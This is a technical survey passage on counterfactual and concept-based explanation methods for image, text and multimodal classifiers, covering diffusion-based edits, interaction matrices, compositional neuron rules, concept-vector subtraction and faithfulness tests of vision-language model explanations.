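For every pair, the version that flipped more images also changed them more. This trade-off depends partly on how good the search is, since CLEAR, the newer method, flipped at least 99.9% of images on each pair with similarities of 0.96 to 0.98. But for any one method, pushing harder for a flip usually changes the image more. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) describes an earlier method, DiME, which gives more weight to changing the answer whenever it fails to find a flip. When the same researchers later tried DiME's default settings on sharper photos of faces, it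 flipped only 41% of them. Giving more weight to changing the answer raised this to 97%.

In the DiME experiments, realism and closeness were scored only on successful edits, which is another reason to read closeness scores together with flip rates. A method that fails on every difficult case can score better than one that changes the decision in those cases with larger edits.

### From swapped regions to diffusion models

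Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, used parts of existing photos instead of generating new images. To explain why a classifier called a bird a crested auklet and not a red-faced cormorant, they took a photo it had classified as a cormorant and moved parts of it into the auklet photo. The swaps take place inside the network, on a grid where each cell holds numbers that describe one area of the picture. At each step, the method tries every cell from the cormorant photo in every position of the auklet photo, or 65,536 combinations for a 16 by 16 grid. It keeps the swap that most raises the probability of "cormorant" and repeats the process until the classifier's answer changes. For the auklet, the result was two boxes, one around each bird's beak.

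This search can replace a piece of head with a piece of wing. *Making Heads or Tails* (Ghadiyaram, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allowed swaps only between matching parts. This made the explanations 27% more consistent than a competing method's and about ten times faster to compute.

One way to edit the pixels directly is to follow the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the score, and adjust the pixels until the answer flips. This usually produces an adversarial example, an image with a pattern of noise that people can't see but that changes the classifier's answer. The image is a valid counterfactual and extremely close to the original, but people learn nothing from it. *V-CECE* describes the same problem in less extreme cases, where scattered pixel edits flip the label and do well on the usual measures but don't help people.

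DiME and ACE address this with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. DiME adds some noise to the photo and removes it in small steps. At each step it estimates the clean image, gives that estimate to the classifier, and nudges the image towards the target answer while keeping it similar to the original. ACE uses an ordinary adversarial attack but adds noise to every candidate and removes it again before the classifier receives it. This removes most invisible patterns, so the attack has to make changes that survive the process, such as a different mouth.

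The noise also causes unintended edits. Jeanneret and colleagues found that trying to change a smile could also change the hairstyle. If the model's answer then flips, we can't tell which change caused it. ACE therefore marks the area that changed most and restores the original image everywhere else.

CLEAR, from October 2026, faces the same problem in another form. It is about 58 times as fast as DiME because it edits a compressed version of the image, but compressing and decompressing slightly alters the whole image. Zeng and colleagues paste the original pixels back outside the editable region, so nothing there changes. They point out that this doesn't show that the region was the right one. CLEAR chooses the region with Grad-CAM, a method for making heatmaps, so the explanation may leave out evidence that the heatmap misses. The method in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations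 Through Region Constraint* also lets users draw the region themselves. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) adds a check that edits made by general image editors stayed local.

A realistic edit can still be adversarial. Bender and colleagues argue that a classifier's score has small irregularities even among realistic images, and the smallest edit that changes the decision may exploit one of them. They train a smoother copy of the classifier, use it to guide the search, and confirm that the edit also changes the original classifier's decision. This suits explanations of the classifier's usual behaviour, but if a faint texture decides many of its answers, a method that filters out fragile edits will hide that weakness.

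### Rewriting text

A person can read every changed word in a text, so text has no exact equivalent of invisible noise. It is hard to make a small edit that still reads naturally. Ross and colleagues' method, MiCE, first trains a language model to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. It then hides the words that most influence the classifier's score, has the language model fill the gaps to fit the target label, and adjusts the number of hidden words to find a small edit that works. It keeps the three best candidates and tries up to three rounds.

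MiCE flipped every one of 5,000 film reviews from positive to negative or the reverse, with edits equal to 17.3% of the words on average. When it hid random words instead, the edits grew to 25.7%. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, it flipped 91.5% of answers but changed about a third of the words, which makes it hard to interpret an edit as one reason for an answer.

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates edits to a sentence without requiring them to change the classifier's answer. Users choose the kind of edit, such as a negation, an insertion or a deletion, and can mark where it should go. Crowd workers thought that 76% to 86% of the resulting sentences, depending on the dataset, were probably written by native speakers. Many of the edits leave the classifier's answer unchanged, and Wu and colleagues consider these just as important. In their example, an explanation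 marks "great" and "kids" as important in "It is great for kids", but the classifier still gives a positive answer after an edit to "It is great for no one". A search that kept only edits that change the answer would discard this one, although it reveals a mistake.

### VOCCE and edits to separate objects

Diffusion methods such as DiME and ACE treat the image as a whole and don't represent objects, such as a traffic light and a pedestrian, separately. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (ICML 2026) introduces VOCCE, which represents an image as a set of slots. Each slot is a vector that stands for one object or part, and a diffusion model generates the image from the slots.

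Given an image and a target label, VOCCE guides denoising towards that label, as DiME does, while using the classifier's gradients to change the slots. In principle, it could turn a traffic light from red to green by changing one slot, without altering the pedestrian. The explanation would then involve only a few objects, which are easier to name than pixels.

Changing a slot freely could produce a vector that matches no real object. VOCCE therefore fits the slots with a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model made of several overlapping clusters, and penalises values far from every cluster. The denoising filter in ACE serves the same purpose for pixels.

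The researchers tested VOCCE on ClevrTex, a set of computer-generated scenes of textured shapes, and on photos of faces. They report that its edits were more local and closer to the originals than those of earlier methods, and that people in a user study preferred them as more meaningful and subtle. This preference is evidence that the edits are plausible, but it doesn't show that the classifier relied on the same objects as the people did. The advantage also depends on how well the slots separate objects. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (Nguyen, Takida and colleagues, 2026) describes slots that mix with one another and match the image poorly. If a slot contains the traffic light and part of the pole, an edit to "the light" will change both.

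### The search in Counterfactual Modality Attribution

VOCCE edits only images and needs the classifier's gradients, which companies don't usually provide for their models. Counterfactual Modality Attribution, a method by Hasić and colleagues, needs only class scores. Its search for references edits images and text together and accepts any answer other than the original.

**Image proposals.** The search adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. It can redraw the whole image or only a small window, and it scores different windows to find promising ones. At every step, it replaces the area outside the window with a noisy copy of the original, so that area is unchanged once all the noise is gone.

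**Text proposals.** A second diffusion model hides whole sentences of a report, or lines of a record, and replaces them with sentences from the training data or with nothing. The smallest possible text edit is therefore a whole sentence, and the search cannot test "cough" apart from the words around it. The search drops replacements that are too unlikely in context. It picks among the rest at random, with weights

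weight = rᵃ × (1 − p)ᵍ

where r is how likely the sentence is compared with the most likely one, p is the probability of the original answer after the replacement, and a and g set the balance between natural text and a changed answer. Suppose a and g are both 1. The most likely sentence has r = 1 and leaves "pneumonia" at 60%, so its weight is 0.4. Another is half as likely but lowers "pneumonia" to 10%, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The search would choose the second slightly more often.

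**Steering.** The search runs many candidates at once, each with a new text and a partly denoised image. Periodically, it estimates each candidate's finished image, runs the classifier on the image and text, and sets the candidate's weight to (1 − p)^λ, where p is the probability of the original decision and λ is the steering strength. If λ is 1 and the probability of "pneumonia" falls from 90% to 60%, the candidate's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The search then copies candidates with high weights and drops those with low ones.

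The class score influences both which text the search proposes and which text it selects, but for images it influences only selection. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this difference can affect which references the search finds. The search also scores new text next to the *original* image. If the X-ray alone is enough for "pneumonia", every new sentence leaves the score just as high, so the search can't use the score to choose which sentences to change. The method can still find an edit to both image and text, but finding the useful text then depends partly on luck.

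Once a candidate has changed the classifier's answer, the search tests its stability by adding noise to the image and removing it again several times. It accepts the candidate only if the classifier gives the same new answer every time. This rejects many flips that depend on a fragile pattern of pixels, but it doesn't vary the text or check whether the image and text make sense together. Because Hasić and colleagues trained the two diffusion models separately, the edited image and text can contradict each other, and a flip might then reflect the contradiction more than either edit.

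**Selecting references.** The search keeps up to a set number of accepted candidates. It favours different texts and ranks candidates by closeness, which combines the amount of image change with a penalty for edited text. There is no natural way to compare the size of a change to a sentence with that of a change to a patch of lung, so the size of the penalty partly determines whether the closest edit is in the image or the text.

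Keeping several edits matters because equally small ones can have very different implications. In an example from Bender and colleagues, a classifier stops labelling a person blond if their hair is darkened, but also if a beard is added. With only the first edit, the classifier would look sensible, but the second reveals a shortcut. Bender and colleagues' method looks for such alternatives by preventing each new search from repeating changes already found. Hasić and colleagues' method similarly prefers different texts, but it doesn't ensure that the image edits differ.

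If no candidate passes, the search keeps the one with the lowest score for the original answer and marks the search as unsuccessful. This edit isn't a counterfactual explanation, but the contributions still add up when it is used as the reference, so someone who looked only at the percentages wouldn't notice the failure. The mark therefore has to stay with the result.

### How good the edits were

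Hasić and colleagues tested the search on two datasets. Synthetic MNIST pairs coloured handwritten digits with short text records, and OpenI pairs chest X-rays with radiology reports. The results are averages over three runs:

| Measure | Synthetic MNIST | OpenI |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 100% | 98.5% |
| SSIM, image similarity (1 = identical) | 0.867 | 0.951 |
| LPIPS, perceived image difference (0 = identical) | 0.078 | 0.036 |
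| BLEU-4, text overlap (1 = identical) | 0.852 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity of the edited text (lower = more predictable) | 69.8 | 88.3 |

The X-rays changed less than the digits, while the reports changed more than the short records. The image scores average over the whole picture, so they can stay high even when a small edit removes everything that matters to a doctor. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed a similar bias in a common measure of realism, because most pixels in a counterfactual image are unchanged. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text, so a fluent sentence can score well and still be wrong for the patient. For the Synthetic MNIST records, perplexity was 69.5 before the edits and barely changed afterward.

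The flip rates are high, but they come from classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, and the X-ray classifier had only two answers, normal and abnormal. The rates are weak evidence about open-ended questions or about images unlike those the diffusion models were trained on. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) tries to reduce this dependence on training images in image-only explanations by using large, ready-made image generators instead of training one for each dataset.

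Each input takes 45 to 71 seconds, which is too slow for a doctor waiting for an answer. An audit of a thousand cases would take roughly 12 to 20 hours on one GPU, which is acceptable.

### Reading the image, text and joint edits together

For one test, Hasić and colleagues put a hospital marker, the letters RVS, on some of the X-rays as a shortcut for the label "abnormal". In one case where the classifier predicted "abnormal", removing the marker changed the prediction to "normal", but editing only the report did not.

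The image edit shows that the marker was necessary for "abnormal" in this case. The text edit is weaker evidence because it shows only that those particular changes to the report weren't enough. A different sentence might have mattered, and the score may have fallen a long way without reaching the threshold. If the search had found only an edit that both removed the marker and rewrote the report, we couldn't have told which change caused the flip to "normal".

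The three results are most useful when the joint edit combines exactly the same image edit and text edit:

| Image edit alone | Text edit alone | Both edits | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | No flip | Flip | The edited part of the image was necessary |
| No flip | Flip | Flip | The edited text was necessary |
| Flip | Flip | Flip | Both were necessary |
| No flip | No flip | Flip | Either one was enough |
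| Flip | Flip | No flip | The answer may depend on whether they match |

The joint edit flips the answer in four of the five rows, so it is not very informative by itself. But without it, redundant evidence would look irrelevant.

The pattern in the last row is easy to produce. Suppose a model judges whether a caption matches a photo, and it answers yes for a photo of a dog with a caption that mentions a dog. Changing the dog to a cat in only the photo or only the caption flips the answer to no. If both are changed, they match again, so the correct answer for this kind of task is still yes. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) describes an automatic way to create such edited pairs of images and captions.

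The new answer an edit produces also matters. In another of Hasić and colleagues' examples, a small marker in the corner caused a classifier to label a handwritten 7 as a 0. Removing the marker changed the answer to 7, editing only the text left it at 0, and the joint edit changed it to 8. Both 7 and 8 count as flips, but only the 7 shows that the classifier could classify the digit correctly without the marker.

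Medical flips are harder to judge because the right answer after an edit is often unclear. Hasić and colleagues also describe a classifier that answered "pneumothorax" (air trapped around a lung) because of a tube visible in the X-ray, although according to the report there was no pneumothorax. Removing the tube changed the answer to "pleural effusion". The flip shows that the classifier relied on the tube, but it isn't evidence that the new diagnosis is right, because erasing the tube doesn't change what is wrong with the patient. An edit to the lung itself may produce an image that looks like a real X-ray but shows a pattern that no disease produces. Neither the flip rate nor the similarity scores would detect this, so someone who can read X-rays has to look at the edited image.

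## Building explanations from regions, phrases and concepts

An edit can show that a hospital marker or a sentence affected an answer, but an answer often depends on several pieces of evidence together, as the parking answer does. Researchers build explanations from such pieces in three main ways: they pair image regions with words, join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, or remove concepts from the vector that represents an image.

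### Pairing image regions with words

A single interaction between the whole photo and the whole message doesn't show which part of the photo works with which word. *MultiSHAP* computes an interaction for every such pair. It cuts the image into m patches and the text into n tokens, and fills in an m × n matrix. For patch p and token t, it picks a random set S of the other patches and tokens, hides the rest, and compares four scores:

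Δ = v(S, p, t) − v(S, p) − v(S, t) + v(S)

The entry for p and t is the average of Δ over many such sets, because the other words and patches can change how much a pair adds.

Suppose the parking photo has two patches, one with the sign and one with parked cars, and only the words "Sunday" and "park" matter in the message. The class score is for "no". If "park" is hidden, the sign and "Sunday" together add 2 more than they add separately. If "park" is present, they add 4 more. Each case gets half the weight, so the entry is 3. The parked cars suggest that people may park there, so together with "park" they lower the score by 1. The full matrix is:

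| | "Sunday" | "park" |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 3 | 1 |
| **Parked cars** | 0 | −1 |

The entry for the sign and "park" is 1 because "park" strengthens the sign's effect by 2 only when "Sunday" is present. The four entries add up to 3, which in this example equals the interaction between the whole photo and the whole message. These two values don't always match, because MultiSHAP uses the older Shapley interaction index.

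The largest entry is for the right pair, but the matrix has no entry for "Sunday" and "park" together, because both are words, and none for what the sign contributes alone. It also doesn't show which rule the model used. A model that understood the ban and compared the days could produce the same 3 as a model that answered "no" whenever the photo and the message named the same day. Testing both models on a photo of a sign that *allows* parking on Sundays would tell them apart.

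The researchers summarise each matrix with a synergy ratio, which is the sum of the positive entries divided by the sum of all entries with their signs dropped. For the parking matrix it is 4 / 5, or 0.8. They tested three models on 500 random examples from each of four datasets, with every image cut into 49 patches:

| Task | Model | Mean synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about everyday photos (VQAv2) | ViLT | 0.515 |
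| Rare diseases from photos of faces (GMDB) | GestaltMML | 0.517 |
| Matching photos and captions (MSCOCO) | CLIP | 0.558 |
| Matching photos and captions (Flickr30K) | CLIP | 0.537 |

All four averages are close to 0.5, but random noise around zero would also give that value. The first two are almost equal, although the models answered 75% and 63% of the questions correctly. Across three genetic syndromes, the ratio was highest for the syndrome with the most distinctive facial features (0.61) and lowest for the one with the least distinctive (0.54). This is consistent with the model combining the face with the question, but three groups are too few to establish a pattern.

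Individual cases are more informative. ViLT correctly answered no when asked "Are both dogs white?" about a photo of one white dog and one brown dog. The brown dog had positive interactions with the question, the white dog had negative ones, and the ratio was 0.41. When asked about the colour of a bottle top in a fridge, ViLT answered "orange" instead of "white". The matrix had strong positive entries for colourful objects lower in the fridge, and the ratio was higher, at 0.62. The ratio is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the model combined the right evidence.

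The paper defines the class score as the score of the predicted answer in one place and of the correct answer in another. These are the same when the model is right, but they differ in the bottle example. There, a positive entry supports "orange" under one definition and "white" under the other, so the heatmap could have opposite meanings. The exact formula also contains a factor of one half that the sampling procedure omits, although this changes no signs or ratios.

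The experiments did not remove the highest-scoring patches and words to see whether the answer changed, so the heatmaps are better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that the highlighted inputs affected the answer. The method has the advantage of needing only the model's scores, but it is slow. With 128 random sets, it took 70 seconds per question on a laptop, and the time grows with the number of patches multiplied by the number of tokens.

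### DIME and MultiViz

Two earlier methods also separate the effects of each modality from their interaction. Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, swap in images and texts from other examples and average the scores:

interaction = M(I, T) − average over images − average over texts + average over both

M(I, T) is the score for the original pair. The first average is over different images with the text fixed, and the second is over different texts with the image fixed. This is the four-score calculation with many references instead of one. DIME then hides pieces of the image or text and fits a weighted sum to the interaction, much as LEMON does for the whole score. It does the same for the part of the score without the interaction, so it produces two heatmaps of the image and two sets of word weights.

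In one example, the model LXMERT answered "glass" when asked what a table was made of. The image-only heatmap marked a glass bottle, a wine glass and the glass table, all of which could suggest "glass" without the question. The interaction heatmap marked only the table. An ordinary heatmap marked both the table and the bottle, so it did not show whether the model had used the right object.

Lyu and colleagues also replaced questions with different ones about the same photo. For LXMERT, the image-only heatmaps changed by an average cosine distance of only 0.001, while the interaction heatmaps changed by 0.808. The small image-only change follows almost directly from the formula, which averages over questions, so it is mainly a check that the code works. The larger change shows that the interaction heatmap responds to the question. In 8 of 118 examples, LXMERT picked out the wrong object, which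 happened to share the property the question asked about. When asked about a dog's paws, for instance, it used a nearby cat that was also white.

DIME scores every combination of the sampled images and texts, so 100 examples require 10,000 model runs before the first explanation. *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using gradients. It measures how a small change to a word such as "birds" affects the score, then how a change to each pixel would alter that effect. In the paper's example, this highlights all the birds in the photo. If a model only adds an image score to a text score, the result is zero everywhere. But gradients describe tiny changes, so they can also be near zero when removing the whole bird would have a large effect.

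MultiViz also explains the last step of the decision. It approximates the answer as a weighted sum of a few units in the model's final hidden layer, and shows which inputs activate each unit so that people can name what it responds to. Liang and colleagues used this method to find a bug in LXMERT. They looked at the five units most active on wrong answers and found that two responded to questions about colour. On examples where the correct or predicted answer was "blue", the model was right only 5.5% of the time. They traced the errors to widely used code that swapped the red and blue channels of every image. The interaction heatmaps often looked right in these cases, so pairing regions with words would not have revealed the fault.

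### Rules made with AND, OR and NOT

A rule can state what a heatmap leaves unsaid, such as that a unit responds to water but not to blue water. Mu and Andreas's method in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* finds rules of this kind by comparing a unit's activity with labelled images. Every pixel in the images has labels such as "water", "river" or "blue". The method marks the 0.5% of positions where the unit is most active, then measures how well they overlap with a concept:

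overlap = positions in both / positions in either

Suppose a unit is active at 100 positions. "Water" covers 150 positions, including 60 of the active ones, so the overlap is 60 / (100 + 150 − 60), or 0.32. "Water AND NOT blue" covers 80 positions, including 55 of the active ones, so its overlap is 55 / (100 + 80 − 55), or 0.44. The second rule covers five fewer active positions, but its higher overlap makes it a better description of the unit.

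With 1,105 concepts, there are far too many rules to try, so the method uses a beam search. It starts with the ten single concepts that overlap best. It then extends each with every concept, using AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten best longer rules. It repeats this step until the rules reach a chosen length, usually ten concepts for images. The search can miss the best rule if that rule's first few concepts score poorly.

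Longer rules matched the units' activity more closely. For one unit in an image classifier, the best single concept was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A ten-concept rule raised the overlap to 0.17 and showed that the unit responded to sports fields in general but not to football fields. Across all 512 units in the layer, the average overlap rose by 68%, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for rules of up to ten concepts. Even the longer rules left most of the units' activity unexplained.

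OR also makes it easy to produce a rule that fits but means little. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination, while the others responded to at least some unrelated things. Sometimes a rule looks arbitrary because the list of concepts lacks the right one. For example, one rule was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but the dataset had no label for vertical rails, so the search couldn't name them.

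The overlap score measures how well a rule describes where a unit is active in images that people have labelled. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, instead test a description by using an image generator to make new images from it. Their score is the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than a control image does, so 0.5 is chance. They checked the score on output units of the classifier ResNet18, whose correct descriptions are known. The correct descriptions scored 0.98 on average and random ones scored 0.47.

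Both scores concern individual units, and a rule can describe a unit perfectly even if the unit has no effect on the model's answer. To connect units to decisions, Mu and Andreas looked for units with large weights towards a particular class and used the units' rules to design edits to photos. A unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the label "swimming hole", and turning the water blue in a photo changed the label to "grotto" in several networks. Another unit contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photo of a corridor changed the label to "clean room", though only in the network that contained the unit.

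These edits show that the rules can predict how to change an answer. However, Mu and Andreas chose the examples by hand and do not give a success rate. An igloo also activates other units, so the edit alone does not prove that this unit caused the change. Holding the unit fixed while adding the igloo would be a more direct test. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the rules as causal proof.

None of their models combined images with text, but one compared two sentences, and its rules recorded which sentence each word came from. For example, one unit was active when "nobody" appeared in the second sentence, and it pushed the model towards predicting a contradiction. When the researchers changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model wrongly predicted a contradiction. A rule for the parking decision would need to record whether a concept came from the photo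 or the message, and similar labels could do this.

### Subtracting concepts from an image's vector

Some models turn images and text into vectors in the same space, so that a photo of a wedding lies close to the phrase "a wedding". This allows arithmetic between image and text vectors. Subtracting the vector for "baby" from a photo's vector should give roughly the vector for the same photo without the baby, with no need to generate the edited image.

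*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) explains why a classifier labels a photo as private rather than public. In its method, DeX, a vision-language model describes the photo, and a language model turns the description into tags such as "man", "woman" and "romantic moment". DeX then forms every combination of one, two or three tags, so ten tags give 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 candidates.

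For each candidate c, DeX computes a direction by subtracting the vector for a neutral phrase, such as "a photo of object", from the vector for a phrase that contains the concept. It scales this direction to length 1 and subtracts it from the photo's vector x:

direction e = text vector with the concept − neutral text vector, scaled to length 1

edited vector = x − e

If the classifier labels the edited vector as public, the candidate is a possible explanation. Many candidates usually pass, so DeX compares them on the classifier's confidence in the new label and on the cosine similarity between the edited vector and the original. It discards a candidate if another scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. Suppose "license" scores 0.9 for confidence and 0.62 for similarity, "woman, license" scores 0.8 and 0.60, and "photo" scores 0.7 and 0.66. DeX drops "woman, license"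 because "license" scores higher on both measures. It keeps "license" and "photo" because each scores higher than the other on one measure. From the remaining candidates, it selects the three that differ most in meaning.

All of this depends on whether vectors combine by addition. Baia and Cavallaro tested this on text with OmniBind, the model that supplies their vectors. They took random pairs of concepts and compared the vector for "a, b" with the sum of the vectors for a and b. The mean cosine similarity was 0.61 for 1,000 pairs and 0.53 for triplets, where 1 would mean an identical direction. The average between synonyms of "car" was 0.35. The vectors therefore combine roughly by addition, but a similarity of 0.53 allows considerable error, and DeX uses combinations of three. The test also covered only text, while the method subtracts text vectors from image vectors. For images there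 are only examples, in which removing "baby" also reduced similarity to "one year old" but hardly affected unrelated concepts.

The classifier in these experiments is linear, which limits the explanations in a less obvious way. With weights w, subtracting a concept changes the score by a fixed amount:

w·(x − e) = w·x − w·e

The last term doesn't depend on the photo, so removing "bed" lowers the score for "private" by the same amount in every photo. The photo affects only which tags DeX tries and how far the score has to fall. With this classifier, DeX can't find that a bed matters a lot in one scene and hardly at all in another.

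The similarity measure has a related problem if the photo's vector also has length 1, as is common in such models. Subtracting a concept unrelated to the photo then gives a similarity of 0.71 to the original, compared with 0.63 for a concept whose cosine similarity to the photo is 0.2. Concepts that fit the photo less well would therefore score higher. DeX's average similarity was about 0.64.

DeX found at least one explanation for 99.4% of the correctly labelled private photos in the dataset PrivacyAlert and 92% of those in VISPR. To see how often an arbitrary change would flip the label, Baia and Cavallaro tried adding each of up to 200 random vectors to a photo's vector. At least one of these flipped the label for 22% of the PrivacyAlert photos and 46% of the VISPR photos. When they required a confidence of 0.7, the figures fell to 3% and 26%. Most of DeX's flips therefore seem to depend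 on the concept, but on VISPR a flip without high confidence is weak evidence that the concept mattered.

They compared DeX with CounTEX, an earlier method that also moves an image's vector along concept directions. CounTEX starts from a fixed list of concepts and adjusts a weight for each until the label flips. Its code was not public, so Baia and Cavallaro wrote their own version from the description:

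| | DeX | CounTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Source of concepts | The photo's own description | A fixed list |
| Concepts changed at once | 1 to 3 | Often more than 50 |
| Photos with a flip, PrivacyAlert | 99.4% | 100% |
| Photos with a flip, VISPR | 92% | 100% |
| Concepts found in the photo, PrivacyAlert | 75–77% | 35% |
| Concepts found in the photo, VISPR | 75–77% | 15% |

The last two rows use a separate image tagger and count only CounTEX's top three concepts. CounTEX flips every label, but an explanation with 50 concepts is hard to use, and many of those concepts aren't in the photo. More of DeX's concepts are in the photo, largely because they come from a description of it, though the tagger failed to find about a quarter of them.

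DeX's explanations also revealed a bias in the data. When the researchers grouped them by topic, nudity, sexual content and intimate moments dominated the explanations for PrivacyAlert. Those for VISPR covered more kinds of content, including documents, smartphones and cars with visible number plates. A classifier trained only on PrivacyAlert might therefore learn a narrow idea of privacy and fail to recognise a photo of a passport as private. But DeX can only find factors that appear among its tags. For a photo of six people around a table, the tags included only objects such as chairs, cups and backpacks, so DeX could not test whether the people made the photo private, even though the description mentioned them.

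DeX explains a classifier that takes only images as input. It can show in words which visual factors affected a decision, but it can't show how much an image and a text each affect a model's decision. To do that, the method would need a model that takes both, and it would need to edit the image vector and the text vector separately.

### Choosing which concepts to edit in one photo

*V-CECE* also edits concepts, but it changes the photo itself, so a person can look at the result. To explain why a classifier labels a driving scene "stop" and not "move", it finds the "move" photo whose objects are most similar, then works out the smallest total change that would turn the original photo's list of objects into that photo's list. The size of a replacement is the distance between the two objects in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. The size of an addition or deletion is the object's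 distance from the top of the database.

Suppose the "stop" photo contains a car and a pedestrian, and the "move" photo contains only a truck. Replacing the car with a truck might have a weight of 2 and deleting the pedestrian a weight of 8, for a total of 10. Replacing the pedestrian with a truck and deleting the car would have a higher total, because a pedestrian is less similar in meaning to a truck than a car is. A standard matching algorithm finds the set of edits with the lowest total weight for any two lists.

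The smallest edits are not necessarily the ones that affect the classifier's output. If both lists include "traffic light", the matching does not edit it, even if the light is red in one photo and green in the other. In practice, applying the whole set of edits did not always change the label. The researchers argue that it must, because the edited photo then has the same objects as a photo with the other label, but the two photos can still differ in other ways.

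V-CECE therefore applies the edits one at a time with an image generator and stops when the label changes. It can order them in three ways. A vision-language model can look at the current photo and choose the next edit, or the method can start with the edits that rank highest across all photos in the class. The third way uses only the edits proposed for this photo, in the class-wide order.

On driving scenes, the older image classifier DenseNet changed its label in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the order, after about five edits on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 vision-language model, changed its label in 97% to 98% of cases after two or three. In one scene with a car blocking the road, deleting the car changed Claude's label, while DenseNet's changed only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building and left a halo in the picture.

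The researchers conclude that DenseNet doesn't use concepts the way people do. They may be right, but DenseNet could also have reacted to visual errors, which build up with each edit. In a small survey, people said only about 60% of the edited images looked correct. Some of the six edits in the example may also have been unnecessary, and undoing each in turn would show which.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) connects concepts and edits more closely by building the classifier into the image generator, with a layer of named concepts that guides the changes. This avoids a separate matching step, but it is better suited to designing a new classifier this way than to auditing an existing one.

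### From single edits to a general rule

One edited image can support several explanations. If turning a red metal ball brown changes a classifier's label, the classifier might be detecting red objects, red metal objects, or the absence of brown ones. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) narrows these down by comparing many edits and then testing the rules that emerge.

The method first generates edited images that flip the classifier's label, using tools such as ACE. A vision-language model describes the difference between each original and its edited version. A language model takes all the descriptions, along with the labels before and after editing, and proposes general rules. These rules could be wrong because either model might have hallucinated, so the last stage tests each rule on other images. A quick check measures how often the rule's concept and the label occur together.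 An image editor then adds the concept to images without it and removes it from images that have it.

The main measure is the causal concept effect, or CaCE. Let M be 1 if the classifier assigns the class and 0 if it doesn't:

effect on one image = M(with the concept) − M(without the concept)

CaCE = average effect over all images

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) describes ways to estimate this with an image generator that can switch a concept on or off without changing its other settings. GIFT uses general image editors, which may change other things too. GIFT also reports the share of images that change in the expected direction. If 30 of 100 images change as the rule predicts and 5 change the opposite way, that share is 30% and the CaCE is 25%. A large gap between the two figures suggests that the concept sometimes has the opposite effect.

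Zablocki and colleagues tested GIFT on 12 classifiers trained to detect things like "purple object" or "yellow rubber object" in computer-generated scenes. GIFT ranked the correct rule first for 11 of them. The remaining classifier detected red metal objects, but the language model proposed only "red object", with a CaCE of 42.9%, and "metal object", with 11.6%. The automatic procedure did not combine the two, and when the researchers did so by hand, the CaCE rose to 61.6%.

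CaCE values are hard to compare across classifiers. The correct rule for a classifier that detected metal objects had a CaCE of only 24.2%, lower than that of the incomplete "red object" rule for the other classifier. One likely reason is that many scenes contain several metal objects, so removing one leaves the answer unchanged. CaCE is more useful for ranking rules for the same classifier than for deciding whether a rule is complete.

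For a classifier that labels faces as old or young, adding or removing glasses changed the label as expected in 16% of images, changing the hairline did so in 5%, and changing both did so in 25.4%. The larger combined effect doesn't establish that the classifier requires both concepts, because two separate contributions could produce the same increase. Applying the four-score calculation to the two changes on the same faces would distinguish these possibilities.

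GIFT also found a bias planted in a driving classifier, which had been trained to answer "cannot turn right" whenever there were vehicles in the left lane. It proposed the rule "dense traffic in left lane", which had a CaCE of 45%. The language model no longer proposed this rule when it was given separate captions for each image instead of descriptions of the differences. Even with the full method, the rule ranked second to "dense traffic", which had a CaCE of 51%. Dense traffic usually includes vehicles in the left lane, and it sounds like a sensible reason not to turn right, so someone who read only the top result could have missed the bias.

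## Testing a model's stated reasons by editing the evidence

Many vision-language models can explain their own answers. A model that answers "no" to the parking question might add that the sign bans parking on Sundays. Because this reason refers to the sign, researchers can test it by editing the sign, asking the question again and comparing the replies. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) automated this test in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. In September 2026, they and Thomas Monninger published a revised version, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*.

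### From an explanation to an edited image

The revised test has six steps:

1. The model answers a question about an image and then, in the same conversation, gives its reasons.
2. A separate language model lists the visual concepts that the explanation cites, such as "car" or "red colour", and keeps the two most important.
3. The language model writes an instruction for changing each concept, and an image editor carries it out.
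4. Software checks that the edit changed the intended part of the image.
5. The model answers the same question about the edited image and explains its answer again.
6. A language model acts as a judge and scores the new answer and the new explanation.

In one case, a model cited the strings of a racket as the reason for its answer. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like that of a paddle. The model gave the same answer and again cited the strings, so it failed the test.

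The 2025 version had no automatic check like the one in step 4. In the revised version, software outlines the object that the instruction names. It uses the original image for a change or a removal and the edited image for an addition, because an added object exists only there. The software then aligns the two images and marks every pixel where the colours, edges or local structure differ by more than a set amount. An edit passes if it meets both conditions:

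changed pixels inside the outline / all pixels inside > 10%

changed pixels outside the outline / all pixels outside < 30%

An edit that fails gets one retry, which rescues about 20% of failures. The researchers leave the rest out of the scores.

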